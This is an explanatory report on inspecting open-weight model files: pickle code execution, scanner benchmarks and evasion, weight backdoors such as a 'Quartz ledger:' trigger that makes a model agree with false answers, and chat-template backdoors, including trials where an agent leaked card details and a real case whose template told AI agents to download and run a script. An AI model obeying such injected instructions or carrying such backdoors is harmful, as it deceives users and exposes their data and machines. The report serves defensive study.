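# What inspecting a weight file can and cannot reveal about learned behavior

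## What does a model file contain, and what does it mean to inspect one?

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download and run on their own computer. The download consists mostly of the model's weights, which are numbers the developer set by training the model on examples. Inspecting a model file means examining it for signs that somebody tampered with it, or that the model does things its users never asked for. Most people who download a model had no part in training it, so they can judge it only by its files. They also have many models to choose from. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting Ecosystems*, counted 2,107,935 model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest of the five sharing sites they studied.

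Qwen3.5-2B, a small model from Alibaba's Qwen team, is a typical download. Its thirteen files on Hugging Face total 4.57 GB. A single 4.55 GB file holds the weights, which are roughly 2.3 billion numbers if each takes two bytes, as is common. The numbers are stored in tensors, which are rectangular grids, and every tensor has a name and a shape. The name shows where the tensor belongs in the model. For example, "model.layers.0.mlp.down_proj.weight" is in the first layer. A 64.5 kB index lists which file contains each named tensor, which matters mainly for larger models whose weights fill several files.

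The weights do nothing by themselves. According to *Loading models*, a page in Hugging Face's manual for its Transformers software, the loading program first reads a configuration with settings such as the number of layers and the vocabulary size. It then builds a model of that shape with random weights and replaces them with the downloaded ones. Most of the remaining megabytes belong to the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a number. A 7.76 kB chat template puts the user's message in the format the model expects, with markers that show where each speaker begins. The template is easy to overlook, but editing it can change the model's answers without changing any weights.

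Qwen3.5-2B, like most models, comes without any Python code. Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of the Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. Those models generally need it because standard software doesn't support their design. For instance, a researcher who invents a new way of encoding word order has to ship the program that applies the weights along with the weights. Many people may still encounter custom code, because widely used models such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, include it. Transformers runs this code only if the user turns on the trust_remote_code option. The code then has the same privileges as any other Python program on the machine.

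### Three common formats

Pickle is Python's general way of saving objects to disk. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes it as the default format for weights in PyTorch, a library for training models. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved object. Some of those instructions can call functions, so loading a pickle can run malicious code.

Hugging Face designed the safetensors format to replace pickle. According to the Safetensors documentation, a file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position, and the raw numbers follow. PyTorch's *Safetensors* explains that the format has no executable content. The Transformers library loads safetensors files by default when a repository includes them.

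GGUF stores everything in a single file and is mostly for people who run models on their own machines. The specification from ggml, the software project behind the format, puts metadata first, then a table of tensor names and shapes, then the tensor values. The metadata can include the tokenizer and the chat template. According to Hugging Face's *GGUF*, the format also supports many quantized types, which are weights rounded to fewer bits to save memory.

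### Hostile code and learned behavior

*Pickle Scanning* harmlessly demonstrates how a file can attack the computer that loads it. It saves a sentence as a pickle and then adds an instruction to the file. When the recipient loads the file, the computer prints a taunt and then returns the sentence intact. Siddiq and colleagues cite earlier work on pickled models in which real attackers used the same weakness to open remote-control connections or steal credentials. These are examples of file-level compromise, which means that the file contains hostile code or tampered metadata, regardless of what the model has learned.

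Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, built models with a different kind of defect. If a user asks one of these models for the capital of Peru and says they think it is Quito, the model answers Lima, but if the words "Quartz ledger:" come before the same question, it agrees that the capital is Quito. This defect is a learned behavior, meaning something the model does because of the values of its weights. Nothing in the file attacks the computer, and converting the file to a safer format would not remove the defect.

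Antivirus software works on hostile code because each instruction has a fixed, published meaning. A pickle that calls a dangerous Python function normally has to name that function in the file. Hugging Face therefore extracts the list of functions that a pickle imports, without executing anything, and highlights the suspicious ones. The scanner must be able to parse the file format, however. ClamAV, a general antivirus program that Hugging Face also runs, catches many dangerous files but does not cover pickle exploits.

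Weights have no such table of meanings. The model in most of Khilar's experiments has about 360 million of them. Each weight is a number like 0.013, and the same weight can help calculate both right and wrong answers. Training the same backdoor again from a different random start produces different numbers, so there is no fixed pattern to blacklist. The behavior is not confined to one small part of the model either. In Khilar's tests on a 32-layer model, no block of four layers was necessary for the backdoor, although the first eight layers together were. Researchers can extract some information from weights, but they have no agreed way to identify a behavior from them.

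Microsoft makes the same distinction in a February 2026 post about its backdoor scanner. It recommends malware scanning as a first defense against code in model files and treats behavior trained into the weights as a separate problem. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the model-sharing site scans every file for malware each time somebody uploads a change and marks files as "ok" or infected. An "ok" means the scan found no malware, and it gives no information about what the model learned.

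### Fine-tuning, adapters and backdoors

Developers often start from an existing model, called the base model, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights by small amounts. For example, a weight might go from 0.120 to 0.123, a change of 0.003. The weight delta is the collection of all such changes, calculated as the suspect model's weights minus those of a reference model, a trusted model used for comparison.

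A full fine-tune can change every weight, which takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, uses less memory because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix *W*, the new matrix is *W* + *BA*, where *B* is tall and narrow and *A* is short and wide. If *W* has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, it contains about 4.2 million numbers. With a "rank" of 8, meaning that *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, the two together contain 32,768 numbers, less than 1% as many. However, *BA* can only express changes of a restricted, simple form.

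A developer can merge the addition into the weights or publish it as a separate file, called an adapter. GGUF's naming convention has a label for adapters. An adapter file contains the weight delta in compressed form, while getting the delta from a full fine-tune requires subtracting the base model's weights. A detector that works on adapters may fail on full fine-tunes, or the reverse. Khilar's models are full fine-tunes, except that the table of token embeddings, the first numbers the model looks up for each token, stays fixed. Microsoft tested its scanner on several kinds of fine-tuning, including LoRA.

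Either method can install a backdoor, a learned behavior (the payload) that appears only when the input meets a particular condition (the trigger). For example, Khilar fine-tuned small language models on questions about capital cities in which the user often suggests an answer. In most of the training examples, the correct reply ignored the suggestion. In an eighth of the examples, the question began with "Quartz ledger:" (or another phrase, in other models) and the reply agreed with the user, right or wrong. The phrase is the trigger, and agreement with a false suggestion is the payload. In file-level attacks, "payload" instead means whatever the hostile code does once it runs.

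Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor produces its payload. Khilar measured it with 96 triggered questions per model, so a model that gave the suggested wrong answer on 93 of them would have an attack success rate of 0.97. Khilar also measured clean accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, on a second set of 96 questions without the trigger. Clean accuracy was about 0.88 with or without a successful backdoor, so an owner who tested the model only on ordinary questions would see no sign of the backdoor.

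Guessing the phrase is impractical. The tokenizer in this example splits "Quartz ledger:" into four tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152, so there are nearly six billion billion possible sequences of that length. The search is somewhat easier because the match often doesn't have to be exact. Microsoft found that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often activate the backdoor too, and that in some models a single token from the trigger is enough.

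### Four levels of inspection

A company that offers to "scan" a model could mean any of four activities, and they require very different things.

**Reading the bytes** requires only the file and a program that can parse its format. The inspector can list the functions a pickle imports, or the tensors, shapes and metadata in a safetensors or GGUF file. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* describes fetching a safetensors file's tensor list with a few small requests, without downloading the whole file. This is the right level for finding hostile code, but it is nearly useless against a backdoor like Khilar's, because a clean and a backdoored fine-tune of the same model can have identical tensor names, shapes and file sizes, and differ only in the tensors' values.

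**Computing statistics on the weights** means loading the numbers as data, without running the model, and looking for something unusual, such as a matrix with abnormally large values. The inspector needs an idea of what is normal, which usually comes from other models of the same kind. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research program TrojAI, calls this weight analysis. It describes the method as fast and needing little computation, with its best results on smaller models for which reference sets exist.

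**Comparing with a reference model** shows what changed. The inspector subtracts the trusted model's weights from the suspect model's and studies the difference, so the two models need the same architecture. Quantization complicates the comparison because rounding also changes the weights. The inspector has to know which base model to subtract. GGUF has metadata fields for the parent model's name and address, but whoever writes the file fills them in, so they may be wrong. Subtraction also removes whatever the two models share, so a backdoor that was already in the base model may not appear in the difference.

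Static inspection means examining a file without loading it unsafely or running the model in it. All three levels so far qualify, including Khilar's method, which never runs the suspect model. The method does run the trusted base model, to measure how each token is represented in the deeper layers, and it uses at least five clean fine-tunes to establish what ordinary changes look like.

**Running the model with its internals visible** goes beyond inspecting a file. The inspector feeds text to the model and records both its output and the intermediate calculations. Microsoft's scanner, for example, prompts the model into repeating fragments of its training data, picks out suspicious strings, and scores them partly by the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of the input influences the next token. This method requires suitable hardware, a safe place to run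 an untrusted model, and the weights, since a service that returns only text does not expose attention. The result also depends on which inputs the inspector tried.

Trigger search runs the model many times to find an input or output that exposes a backdoor. It takes more computation than weight statistics but has a better record on large models. Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew.

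### How to measure a detector's errors

Attack success rate describes a backdoor. Other measures describe the detector, and a small invented example is enough to define them. Suppose a detector gives each of ten models a suspicion score. Six of the models are clean and score 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. Four have backdoors and score 5, 7, 9 and 10. Someone has to choose the score at which the detector raises an alarm:

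| Alarm at this score or above | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 0% |
| 7 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| 5 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 6 | 33% |

The false positive rate is the share of clean models that the detector flags. It differs from the chance that a given alarm is false, which also depends on how rare backdoors are. Reese and colleagues found that models can pick up trigger-like weaknesses in ordinary training, for example by learning to associate cows with grassy backgrounds. A detector that flags such a "natural trojan" in a model counted as clean has found a real weakness, even though nobody planted it.

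ROC-AUC summarizes the scores without fixing an alarm level. It is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. The ten models form 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one backdoored and one clean model, and the backdoored model scores higher in 21 of them. In the other three, a backdoored model scoring 5 ranks below clean models scoring 6 and 8, and one scoring 7 ranks below the clean model scoring 8. The ROC-AUC is 21/24, or about 0.88, compared with an average of 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for a perfect ranking.

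A high ROC-AUC does not guarantee a usable alarm. Suppose we apply the same detector to another family of models and every score is 5 points higher. The ranking and the ROC-AUC of 0.88 stay the same, but an alarm level of 7 now flags five of the six clean models.

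## Can a scan tell whether loading the file will run hostile code?

A scan can usually tell whether a model file can run code when someone loads it. It is much less reliable at separating hostile code from the code that legitimate models need. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) cites a finding by the security company JFrog that 95% of the malicious models seen on Hugging Face used the pickle format.

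### Why loading a pickle can run code

A pickle file works like a small program with no branches or loops. Python's loader carries out its instructions one at a time and keeps intermediate results on a stack, where each new item goes on top of the last. Most of the 68 possible instructions are routine, such as putting a number on the stack or adding an item to a list. When the loader reaches the stop instruction, it returns the top item on the stack, which should be the finished model.

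Some instructions import a function or class by name from any Python library on the computer. Others call a function with arguments from the stack. Legitimate models need both. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a library that reads its weights from a separate file. A saved model's pickle records the name of the library's weight-reading function and the name of the file. When somebody loads the pickle, the loader imports that function and calls it with the file name. The function returns a tensor, which later instructions attach to the model.

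The format doesn't limit which function a file can name. If an attacker names one that runs operating-system commands, the loader calls it like any other, with the same access to the computer as the user's other programs. The call happens during loading, before the user has asked the model anything.

Pickle is still common, though less so among new models. Kellas and colleagues found pickles in 44.9% of the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories that had at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) covered only popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found pickles in 929 of 10,023, or 9.3%. The second figure probably better reflects what developers choose today, while the first is closer to what people download, because old models stay online. Even among the new repositories, the most popular pickle, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million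 monthly downloads.

### Lists of forbidden imports

The simplest scanners compare the functions that a file imports with a list of dangerous ones. ModelScan, an open-source scanner from Protect AI, works this way. So does PickleScan, the tool behind Hugging Face's pickle warnings, although it also has a list of imports classed as safe.

A list of forbidden functions is bound to have gaps, because any Python library on the user's machine might contain a function that can run code indirectly. Kellas and colleagues ran ModelScan on 84 malicious files, and it missed nine. Five of the nine used functions that were not on its list, and three fetched more content during loading, which the scan did not check.

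The list also produces false alarms, since a dangerous function can have ordinary uses. Attackers can use Python's "getattr", which looks up a named part of an object, but the popular YOLO image-recognition models also use it when they rebuild their detection layer. Hugging Face had labeled 21 of the recent pickles in Qin and colleagues' survey "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were fine-tuned YOLO models.

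### Lists of permitted imports

A scanner can instead list what a file may import and reject everything else. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* explains why the security company's tool, Fickling, works this way. Nobody can list every dangerous function in every Python library, but most popular models import the same few functions, so a short list of safe ones covers many files. An import counts as safe only if it cannot execute code, read or change parts of other objects, import anything further, or start another round of loading.

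How well this works depends heavily on the list. Trail of Bits built one from 3,000 popular files and reported that it passed 99% of safe files, but Qin and colleagues found that Fickling flagged 99.5% of benign models. Different settings probably explain most of the gap, because the default list Qin and colleagues describe permits only a few built-in items, and almost every real model needs something from a machine-learning library.

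PyTorch's "weights-only" loader, the default since version 2.6, refuses any import that isn't on a permitted list instead of just warning about it. In tests by Kellas and colleagues, it blocked all 84 malicious files but also 95 of 252 benign ones. They were also able to analyze 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered only pickles. In 219 of them, or 15.4%, at least one file needed an import that the loader forbids. People downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in a month.

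Library developers respond by turning PyTorch's protection off. Flair, a text-analysis library, does so because its models need imports that the protection forbids. One Flair model with over a million downloads also triggers a warning from Hugging Face's scanner. Anyone who uses it has to ignore the warning and load the file without the protection. Kellas and colleagues concluded that the model was harmless, but only after reading its operations and the library's source code, which few users will do.

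### A separate policy for each library

PickleBall, the tool that Kellas and colleagues built, writes separate permitted lists for each library, because a Flair model should need only the functions that Flair uses to rebuild its models. PickleBall reads the library's source code, starting from the definition of the model. It notes which classes the model's parts belong to, then which classes those parts contain, and continues until it finds nothing new. It then produces one list of what the file may import and a much shorter list of what it may call. For the YOLOv11 library, the lists have 1,816 and 61 entries.

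A modified loader then enforces the lists. If a file imports something that isn't permitted, the loader substitutes an empty stand-in, which raises an error only if something tries to use it. This way, the many models that carry leftover training information can still load, since that information isn't needed to run them.

PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious files and correctly loaded 201 of the 252 benign ones, compared with 157 for PyTorch's loader. Of the 51 failures, 44 were YOLO models, which failed mostly because their files refer to the library's classes by inconsistent names. PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to write a library's policy and made loading about 2% slower.

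The approach requires the library's source code, sometimes with manual adjustments, and the user has to trust that code. Ohayon and colleagues point out that if an attacker has tampered with the library, PickleBall will treat the attacker's functions as legitimate. An attacker might also combine permitted functions in a harmful way. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack but don't claim to have ruled it out.

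### Decompiling the file and judging the context

A list of imports shows which functions a file uses, but not what it does with them. A decompiler translates the pickle's instructions into a form that a programmer can read. Fickling does this too, and Trail of Bits' *Relishing new Fickling features for securing ML systems* (2024) shows Fickling's report on a malicious sample. The report rates the file "LIKELY_OVERTLY_MALICIOUS" because it contains an unsafe import and creates a variable that it never uses. The import counts for more, but the unused variable suggests that the file called a function for its side effects and not to build part of the model.

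Real models are hard to check because loading them involves so many steps. In Qin and colleagues' data, a full record of one file's loading had about 3,000 steps on average. Their tool, DITTO, follows the pickle's instructions without performing any risky imports or calls. It puts a placeholder where each result would go and tracks how the file uses it. It then discards the routine steps, which leaves about 400 on average, and uses a language model to check whether the rest look like ordinary model loading.

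Qin and colleagues tested DITTO and three older scanners on 959 benign and 92 malicious files. The miss rate is the share of malicious files that a scanner passes as safe.

| Scanner | Files it could analyze (of 1,051) | Miss rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | 1,033 | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | 1,039 | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| DITTO | 1,051 | 0% | 0.7% |

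The error rates count only the files that each scanner could analyze, which makes the older tools look more accurate than they are. None of the three could open seven of the malicious files, so PickleScan's miss rate of zero excludes those seven.

DITTO's result is impressive, but it depends on the language model. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 malicious files, although these were obvious demonstrations that did no real harm. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no errors. Over three runs with the default model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it raised 20 false alarms. In seven of them, DITTO called the file malicious in its verdict but benign in its written explanation. An attacker could also put text in the file to mislead the language model. Qin and colleagues report that DITTO withstood a preliminary test of this, but they accept that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed.

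### Classifiers trained on file features

SafePickle calculates what percentage of a file's instructions belong to each type, without looking at function names. It trains a classifier on these percentages to tell benign files from malicious ones. Ohayon and colleagues collected 727 files from Hugging Face for this, 648 benign and 79 malicious, and labeled them by converting each pickle to ordinary Python code and inspecting it.

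The best classifier caught 87.5% of the malicious files in the test portion and passed 96.9% of the benign ones. Those percentages fit 14 of 16 malicious files and 126 of 130 benign ones, so one malicious file more or less would move the catch rate by about six points. The paper's main result is an F1 score, which combines the share of malicious files caught with the share of alarms that are correct, of 90%, against 63% for the best existing scanner. However, the 90% seems to average the scores for malicious and benign files, while the scanners' scores appear to cover malicious files only. On that basis SafePickle would score about 82%, still a clear lead.

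SafePickle's lead disappears on files from outside its training collection. When Ohayon and colleagues trained the classifier on their own collection and tested it on PickleBall's, it caught 93.0% of the malicious files but passed only 60.8% of the benign ones. PickleScan caught 97.2% and passed 92.6%. A classifier trained on PickleBall's files passed 96% of the benign files in that collection, so SafePickle seems to learn partly from patterns specific to its training collection.

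SafePickle detected all nine test files that imitate published evasion techniques. Nobody has shown how well it would detect files from an adaptive attacker who shapes a file's instruction profile to look normal. Ohayon and colleagues leave that for future work.

### Seven defenses on the same files

PickleBall's test collection has become a common benchmark, so tools can be compared more fairly. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) used it to test several scanners alongside their own tool, ModelShield. ModelShield loads and runs the model in an isolated process and monitors its requests to the operating system, so it is not a static scanner. The table gives their results and Kellas and colleagues' result for PyTorch's loader.

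| Defense | How it decides | Malicious files missed (of 84) | Benign files flagged or blocked (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden imports | 9 | 16 |
| PickleScan | Forbidden and permitted imports | 5 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | Forbidden functions and other static checks | 2 | 91 |
| Fickling | Permitted imports | 82 | 252 |
| PyTorch weights-only loader | Permitted imports, enforced during loading | 0 | 95 |
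| PickleBall | One policy per library, enforced during loading | 0 | 51 |
| ModelShield | Behavior while running | 37 | 0 |

No defense both stops every attack and loads every legitimate model. The two restricted loaders stop every attack but fail to load some legitimate models. ModelShield has the opposite problem and misses some attacks. Of its 37 misses, 23 ran normally but did nothing harmful, and most of those only printed a message. Whether these count as failures is debatable, but they show that many of the benchmark's "malicious" files are demonstrations, so a miss is often less serious than the label suggests. Ali and Case discovered that at least one file is mislabeled, as did Qin and colleagues.

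Fickling's row looks strange. Qin and colleagues found that Fickling missed only 1.2% of the malicious files in a benchmark that includes most of the same files. Ali and Case report that it crashed on or failed to read many files. I think the results differ because the two teams scored those failures differently.

ModelScan's results also vary. Kellas and colleagues found that it flagged 16 of the 252 benign files, and Ali and Case found the same. Ohayon and colleagues reported that it flagged every benign file in nearly the same collection, but they counted any issue in ModelScan's output as an alarm. A published error rate for a scanner therefore means little without the version, the settings and the rule for what counts as an alarm.

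In *Detecting AI Pickling*, a study from the security training organization SANS, Nice (2026) examined whether a company could use static scanning to decide which models to admit to its internal collection. Nice made clean and poisoned files in three common model formats, then ran PickleScan, ModelScan, Fickling and Python's own pickle disassembler on them. The scans could detect the added code, but some tools flagged too many benign models and others missed poisoned files in particular formats. Nice concluded that a pass/fail rule based on a single tool is brittle.

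Test collections are small and partly artificial, so results from models that people have actually shared are also useful. Ali and Case ran ModelShield on 145,000 models uploaded to three sharing sites in March, April and early May 2026. It found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. ModelScan detected 12 of these, PickleScan 23, Fickling 33 and ModelAudit 38. The comparison favors ModelShield because it includes only malicious models that ModelShield caught.

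### When the scanner and the loader read the file differently

A scanner can miss hostile code even when its list is good. In January 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face whose code connected to an outside server and gave it control of the computer. Hugging Face's scanner, PickleScan, had flagged neither. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’* quotes the researcher Karlo Zanki, who thought they looked more like a trial of a new method than an active attack. PyTorch's standard loading function could not open the models as packaged, so few people were likely to have run the code by accident. ReversingLabs thought the unusual packaging was probably also why PickleScan missed them.

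The investigation also exposed a second weakness in PickleScan, which checked that a file was valid before searching it for dangerous functions. Python's loader makes no such check in advance and runs each instruction as it reads it. An invalid file could fail PickleScan's validity check and never be properly searched, but still run its code on the user's machine. ReversingLabs confirmed this with harmless test files. It reported the two malicious models on January 20. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed PickleScan to detect threats in invalid files.

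That repair fixed one mismatch, but there are others, partly because pickle has no official specification. Python comes with two loaders for the format and a disassembler, which PickleScan and ModelScan rely on. In *PickleFuzzer*, Applegate and Kellas (2026) generated random valid pickles, ran them through all three programs, and compared the errors each program raised and what it had stored at the end. They found 14 discrepancies. Four were serious enough to let a malicious file past a scanner, and Python's developers had released six fixes by the time of the paper. The method tests only valid files, so it would not have found PickleScan's weakness with invalid ones.

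Packaging causes further mismatches. Machine-learning libraries often compress pickles or place them inside archives, and a scanner that can't unpack a file the way the library does can't read its instructions. Ali and Case tested this with 25 files based on published evasion techniques. Fifteen replaced a well-known dangerous function with another, and ten mostly varied the packaging.

| Scanner | Function substitutions missed (of 15) | Loading variations missed (of 10) |
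|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 8 | 8 |
| PickleScan | 4 | 7 |
| Fickling | 0 | 7 |
| ModelAudit | 1 | 5 |

Fickling's allowlist caught every substitution, but it couldn't check files that Fickling failed to open. DITTO avoids some of these failures by using the real library to unpack the file, then taking over just before any of the pickle's instructions run.

Attackers do use these weaknesses. On March 27, 2026, someone uploaded a malicious model to Hugging Face that relied on a packaging weakness researchers had already described. None of the site's scanners flagged it until ModelShield did, after it had been up for three days and downloaded 108 times. A careful user could have noticed something wrong without a scanner, because the model was labeled as a Qwen2 model, which should have needed about 300 MB of weights, but the weight file was 10.2 kB.

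### Formats that hold no code

Safetensors avoids the problem because its files contain no instructions, so the loader has no function to import or call. Kellas and colleagues note that the format has had independent security audits, and that GGUF has no known dangerous operations either. But safetensors can't store the model's design, which has to come from a standard library or custom code.

Choosing a repository with safetensors weights isn't enough, because many repositories also keep an old pickle copy. Kellas and colleagues also found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with an extra pickle containing the training settings. Nor does safetensors protect against custom Python code in the repository. Formats other than pickle can also be unsafe. TensorFlow's SavedModel, for example, includes operations that can read files or contact other computers. ModelScan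 and ModelAudit flagged some of these operations in Ali and Case's test attacks, but raised the same alarms on benign models.

### What each result proves

A flagged import is evidence that anyone can check, since a programmer can look at how the file uses the function. What it establishes is that the file is capable of something risky, and most such files turn out to be harmless. When Ali and Case ran four static scanners on 10,000 of their Hugging Face models, the scanners together flagged 565. Manual inspection confirmed eight as malicious. (ModelShield had caught only five of the eight, so the static scanners were still worth running.)

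*Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan et al., 2026) reports the same pattern in an artificial collection of 70 malicious and 65 benign groups of files. ModelAudit flagged all 70 malicious groups, but also 60 of the benign ones because they contained unusual code that could in principle be dangerous. Those 60 alarms would be correct under a policy that bans all such code.

A clean scan means that the scanner found none of the patterns it checks for in the parts of the file it could read. A scan that never finished is easy to mistake for a clean one. In Lan and colleagues' test, ModelScan correctly classified every group it finished scanning, but it finished only 67 of the 135. The unfinished groups included 48 malicious ones. A company that treats "no alarm" as "safe" would have let all 48 through, so an error or a timeout should count as a failed check.

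A code-free format gives the strongest assurance of the three, since the file has no instructions to hide. The program that reads the file may still have bugs, but the format gives the file no way to call a function. Neither the format nor the scans reveal learned behavior. Khilar's "Quartz ledger:" model, saved as safetensors, would correctly pass every scanner in this section because the file contains no hostile code.

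## What can be changed in metadata, and what do hashes and signatures prove?

Someone who republishes a model can change how it behaves without changing its weights or adding code that attacks the computer. The easiest part to change is the chat template, a small program that prepares the text the model reads. In November 2026, a security researcher reported five models on Hugging Face with malicious templates. All five were GGUF files, and two also had a malicious Windows program attached to the end.

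### Where the model ends in a GGUF file

According to the ggml specification, a GGUF file starts with a short header that gives the number of tensors and metadata entries. The metadata and a table of tensors come next, followed by the weights. The table records each tensor's name, shape, number type and offset, which is how far into the data section the tensor starts. Each tensor has to start at a multiple of 32 bytes, unless the metadata sets another interval, so there can be a few bytes of padding between tensors.

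An inspector can use the table to calculate where the model ends. Suppose the data section starts at byte 6,000,000, and the last tensor has an offset of 1,100,000,000 and takes up 8,000,000 bytes. The model ends at byte 1,114,000,000. If the file is 1,125,000,000 bytes long, the last 11,000,000 bytes belong to no tensor, and that is far too many to be padding.

Programs that run GGUF models don't usually make this calculation. The header doesn't record the file's total length, and a loader can find every weight without it. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) explains that llama.cpp and LM Studio, two popular programs for running models at home, read only the byte ranges listed in the file. Extra bytes therefore cause no warning and don't affect the model's answers.

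The safetensors loader is stricter and would reject the file in this example, because it requires the tensors listed in the header to fill the data section exactly. A GGUF loader could make the same check, since the tensor table contains the necessary information.

### What a chat template does to every prompt

A chat template joins a chat's messages into one continuous text for the model and labels who is speaking. The labels differ between models. In NobodyWho's example, the model's own replies are labeled "model" for Gemma 4 and "assistant" for LFM2. The template also adds descriptions of any tools the model can use and the results of using them. The program running the model applies the template before every reply, and the user normally sees only the chat.

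Most templates are written in Jinja2, a templating language with conditions and loops. A template can therefore add a sentence to every prompt, or only when the user's message contains a certain phrase. Models tend to follow such additions because they can look like instructions from whoever set up the system.

An attacker can change a model's replies through the template without changing the weights. Let *W* be the weights, *m* the conversation and *T* the template. The model computes its reply from *W* and *T*(*m*), the text that the template produces. If an attacker replaces *T* with another template *T′*, *W* stays the same but the model's input becomes *T′*(*m*). The attacker can also write *T′* so that *T′*(*m*) differs from *T*(*m*) only when the conversation contains a trigger.

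A user would find it hard to distinguish a compromised template from a backdoor in the weights. However, the compromise is at the file level, and replacing the template removes it completely.

In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on eighteen models from seven families. They asked 500 factual questions under each combination of template (original or altered) and trigger (present or absent). With the original template and no trigger, the models answered 90% of the questions correctly on average. The trigger alone or the altered template alone changed accuracy by an average of less than two percentage points, but the two together cut it to 15%.

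The wrong answers were fluent and believable. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had originally planned for him, a model with the original template correctly answered the priesthood. With the altered template and the trigger, it said his father wanted him to become a doctor.

The consequences are worse if the model can act on the user's behalf. Fogel and colleagues altered a model's template, gave the model control of a web browser and asked it to buy two items from a mock shop. In all four trials that reached the checkout, the model sent the customer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase normally. In three trials that never reached the checkout, it sent nothing. These are small numbers, but the researchers also ran 3,868 trials on two standard tests of AI agents. On one test, the hidden instruction succeeded in 61% of triggered trials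 for one model, 69% for another and 19% for a third.

A more capable model may not help. In Fogel and colleagues' data, the models that followed instructions more faithfully were also easier to exploit, although the study doesn't show that one caused the other.

### Testing the right weights with the wrong template

Suppose a company tests a GGUF model before using it, but its testing software loads only the weights and formats the questions with the original developer's template instead of the one in the file. If the hostile instruction is in the file's template, the model will behave normally even when the test questions include the trigger. The test is fair to the weights, but the company's employees will be using them with the file's template.

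This mistake is easy to make because the template shown on a web page may not be the one in the file. The *Chat Template Editor*, a tool hosted on Hugging Face, warns that for a GGUF repository the site returns the default template from an arbitrary file. A repository often contains several GGUF files, whose templates may differ. Pillar Security, which described template poisoning in July 2025, reported that an attacker can exploit this by showing a clean template online while the download contains a different one.

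Using the template from the downloaded file avoids that problem, but the test still has to include the trigger, as it would for a backdoor in the weights. Reading the template is better because the condition is visible there.

### The Malspark scan

On November 26, 2026, Düzgün's security project, Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the scan examined 572,184 chat templates without running them. The scan found five malicious models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by the next day.

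An account called Mir2k uploaded two of the models, which had 1,946 of the downloads. Both files contained a malicious Windows program after the last tensor. Their templates were clean when they first appeared on November 22 and 24. On November 26 the account replaced the templates, and from then on the models began every reply with a command for the user to run, which would extract the hidden program and start it. The user or some other program had to run the command to infect the computer, so loading the model was not enough.

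The other account, timdedid, uploaded three identical models and tampered only with the template. When the user's message contained a common phrase, the template added a fake system instruction for any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so nobody outside the operation knows what it would have done.

The "2400+ Victims" in Düzgün's title is an overstatement, because Hugging Face counts downloads, and one person can download a model several times or never run the command. Nobody has published the number of infected computers.

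Hugging Face does not appear to have commented publicly on the scan. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that the site disabled all five repositories for breaking its content policy, and that a later count had reached 2,807 downloads by then. *本地AI模型暗藏木馬！Hugging Face驚見5個惡意GGUF模型、下載逾2400次* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese national newspaper 自由時報, repeats Malspark's findings without an independent check.

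The best outside evidence comes from the German website KIberblick. Its *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) confirmed through Hugging Face's programming interface that all five repositories were disabled. It also found that a copy of one timdedid model was still available on November 29 on Ollama, another site for sharing models. The copy's fingerprint matched the one Malspark had published, which confirms that the same file was in circulation. But KIberblick didn't download or analyze the file, so the account of what the files do still comes mainly from Düzgün.

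Existing scanners did not catch these models. ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live files. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face and later removed them. The page for one showed a completed security scan with no warnings. Pickle scanners look for imports, and a template that adds a sentence to a prompt has none.

File size may be another reason. Hugging Face says its malware scan covers every file, but KIberblick, citing the site's documentation, says the scan checks only files under 2 GB. One of the Mir2k models was a version of a Qwen model with 9 billion weights, which would take about 4.5 GB even at four bits per weight.

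### What an inspector can establish

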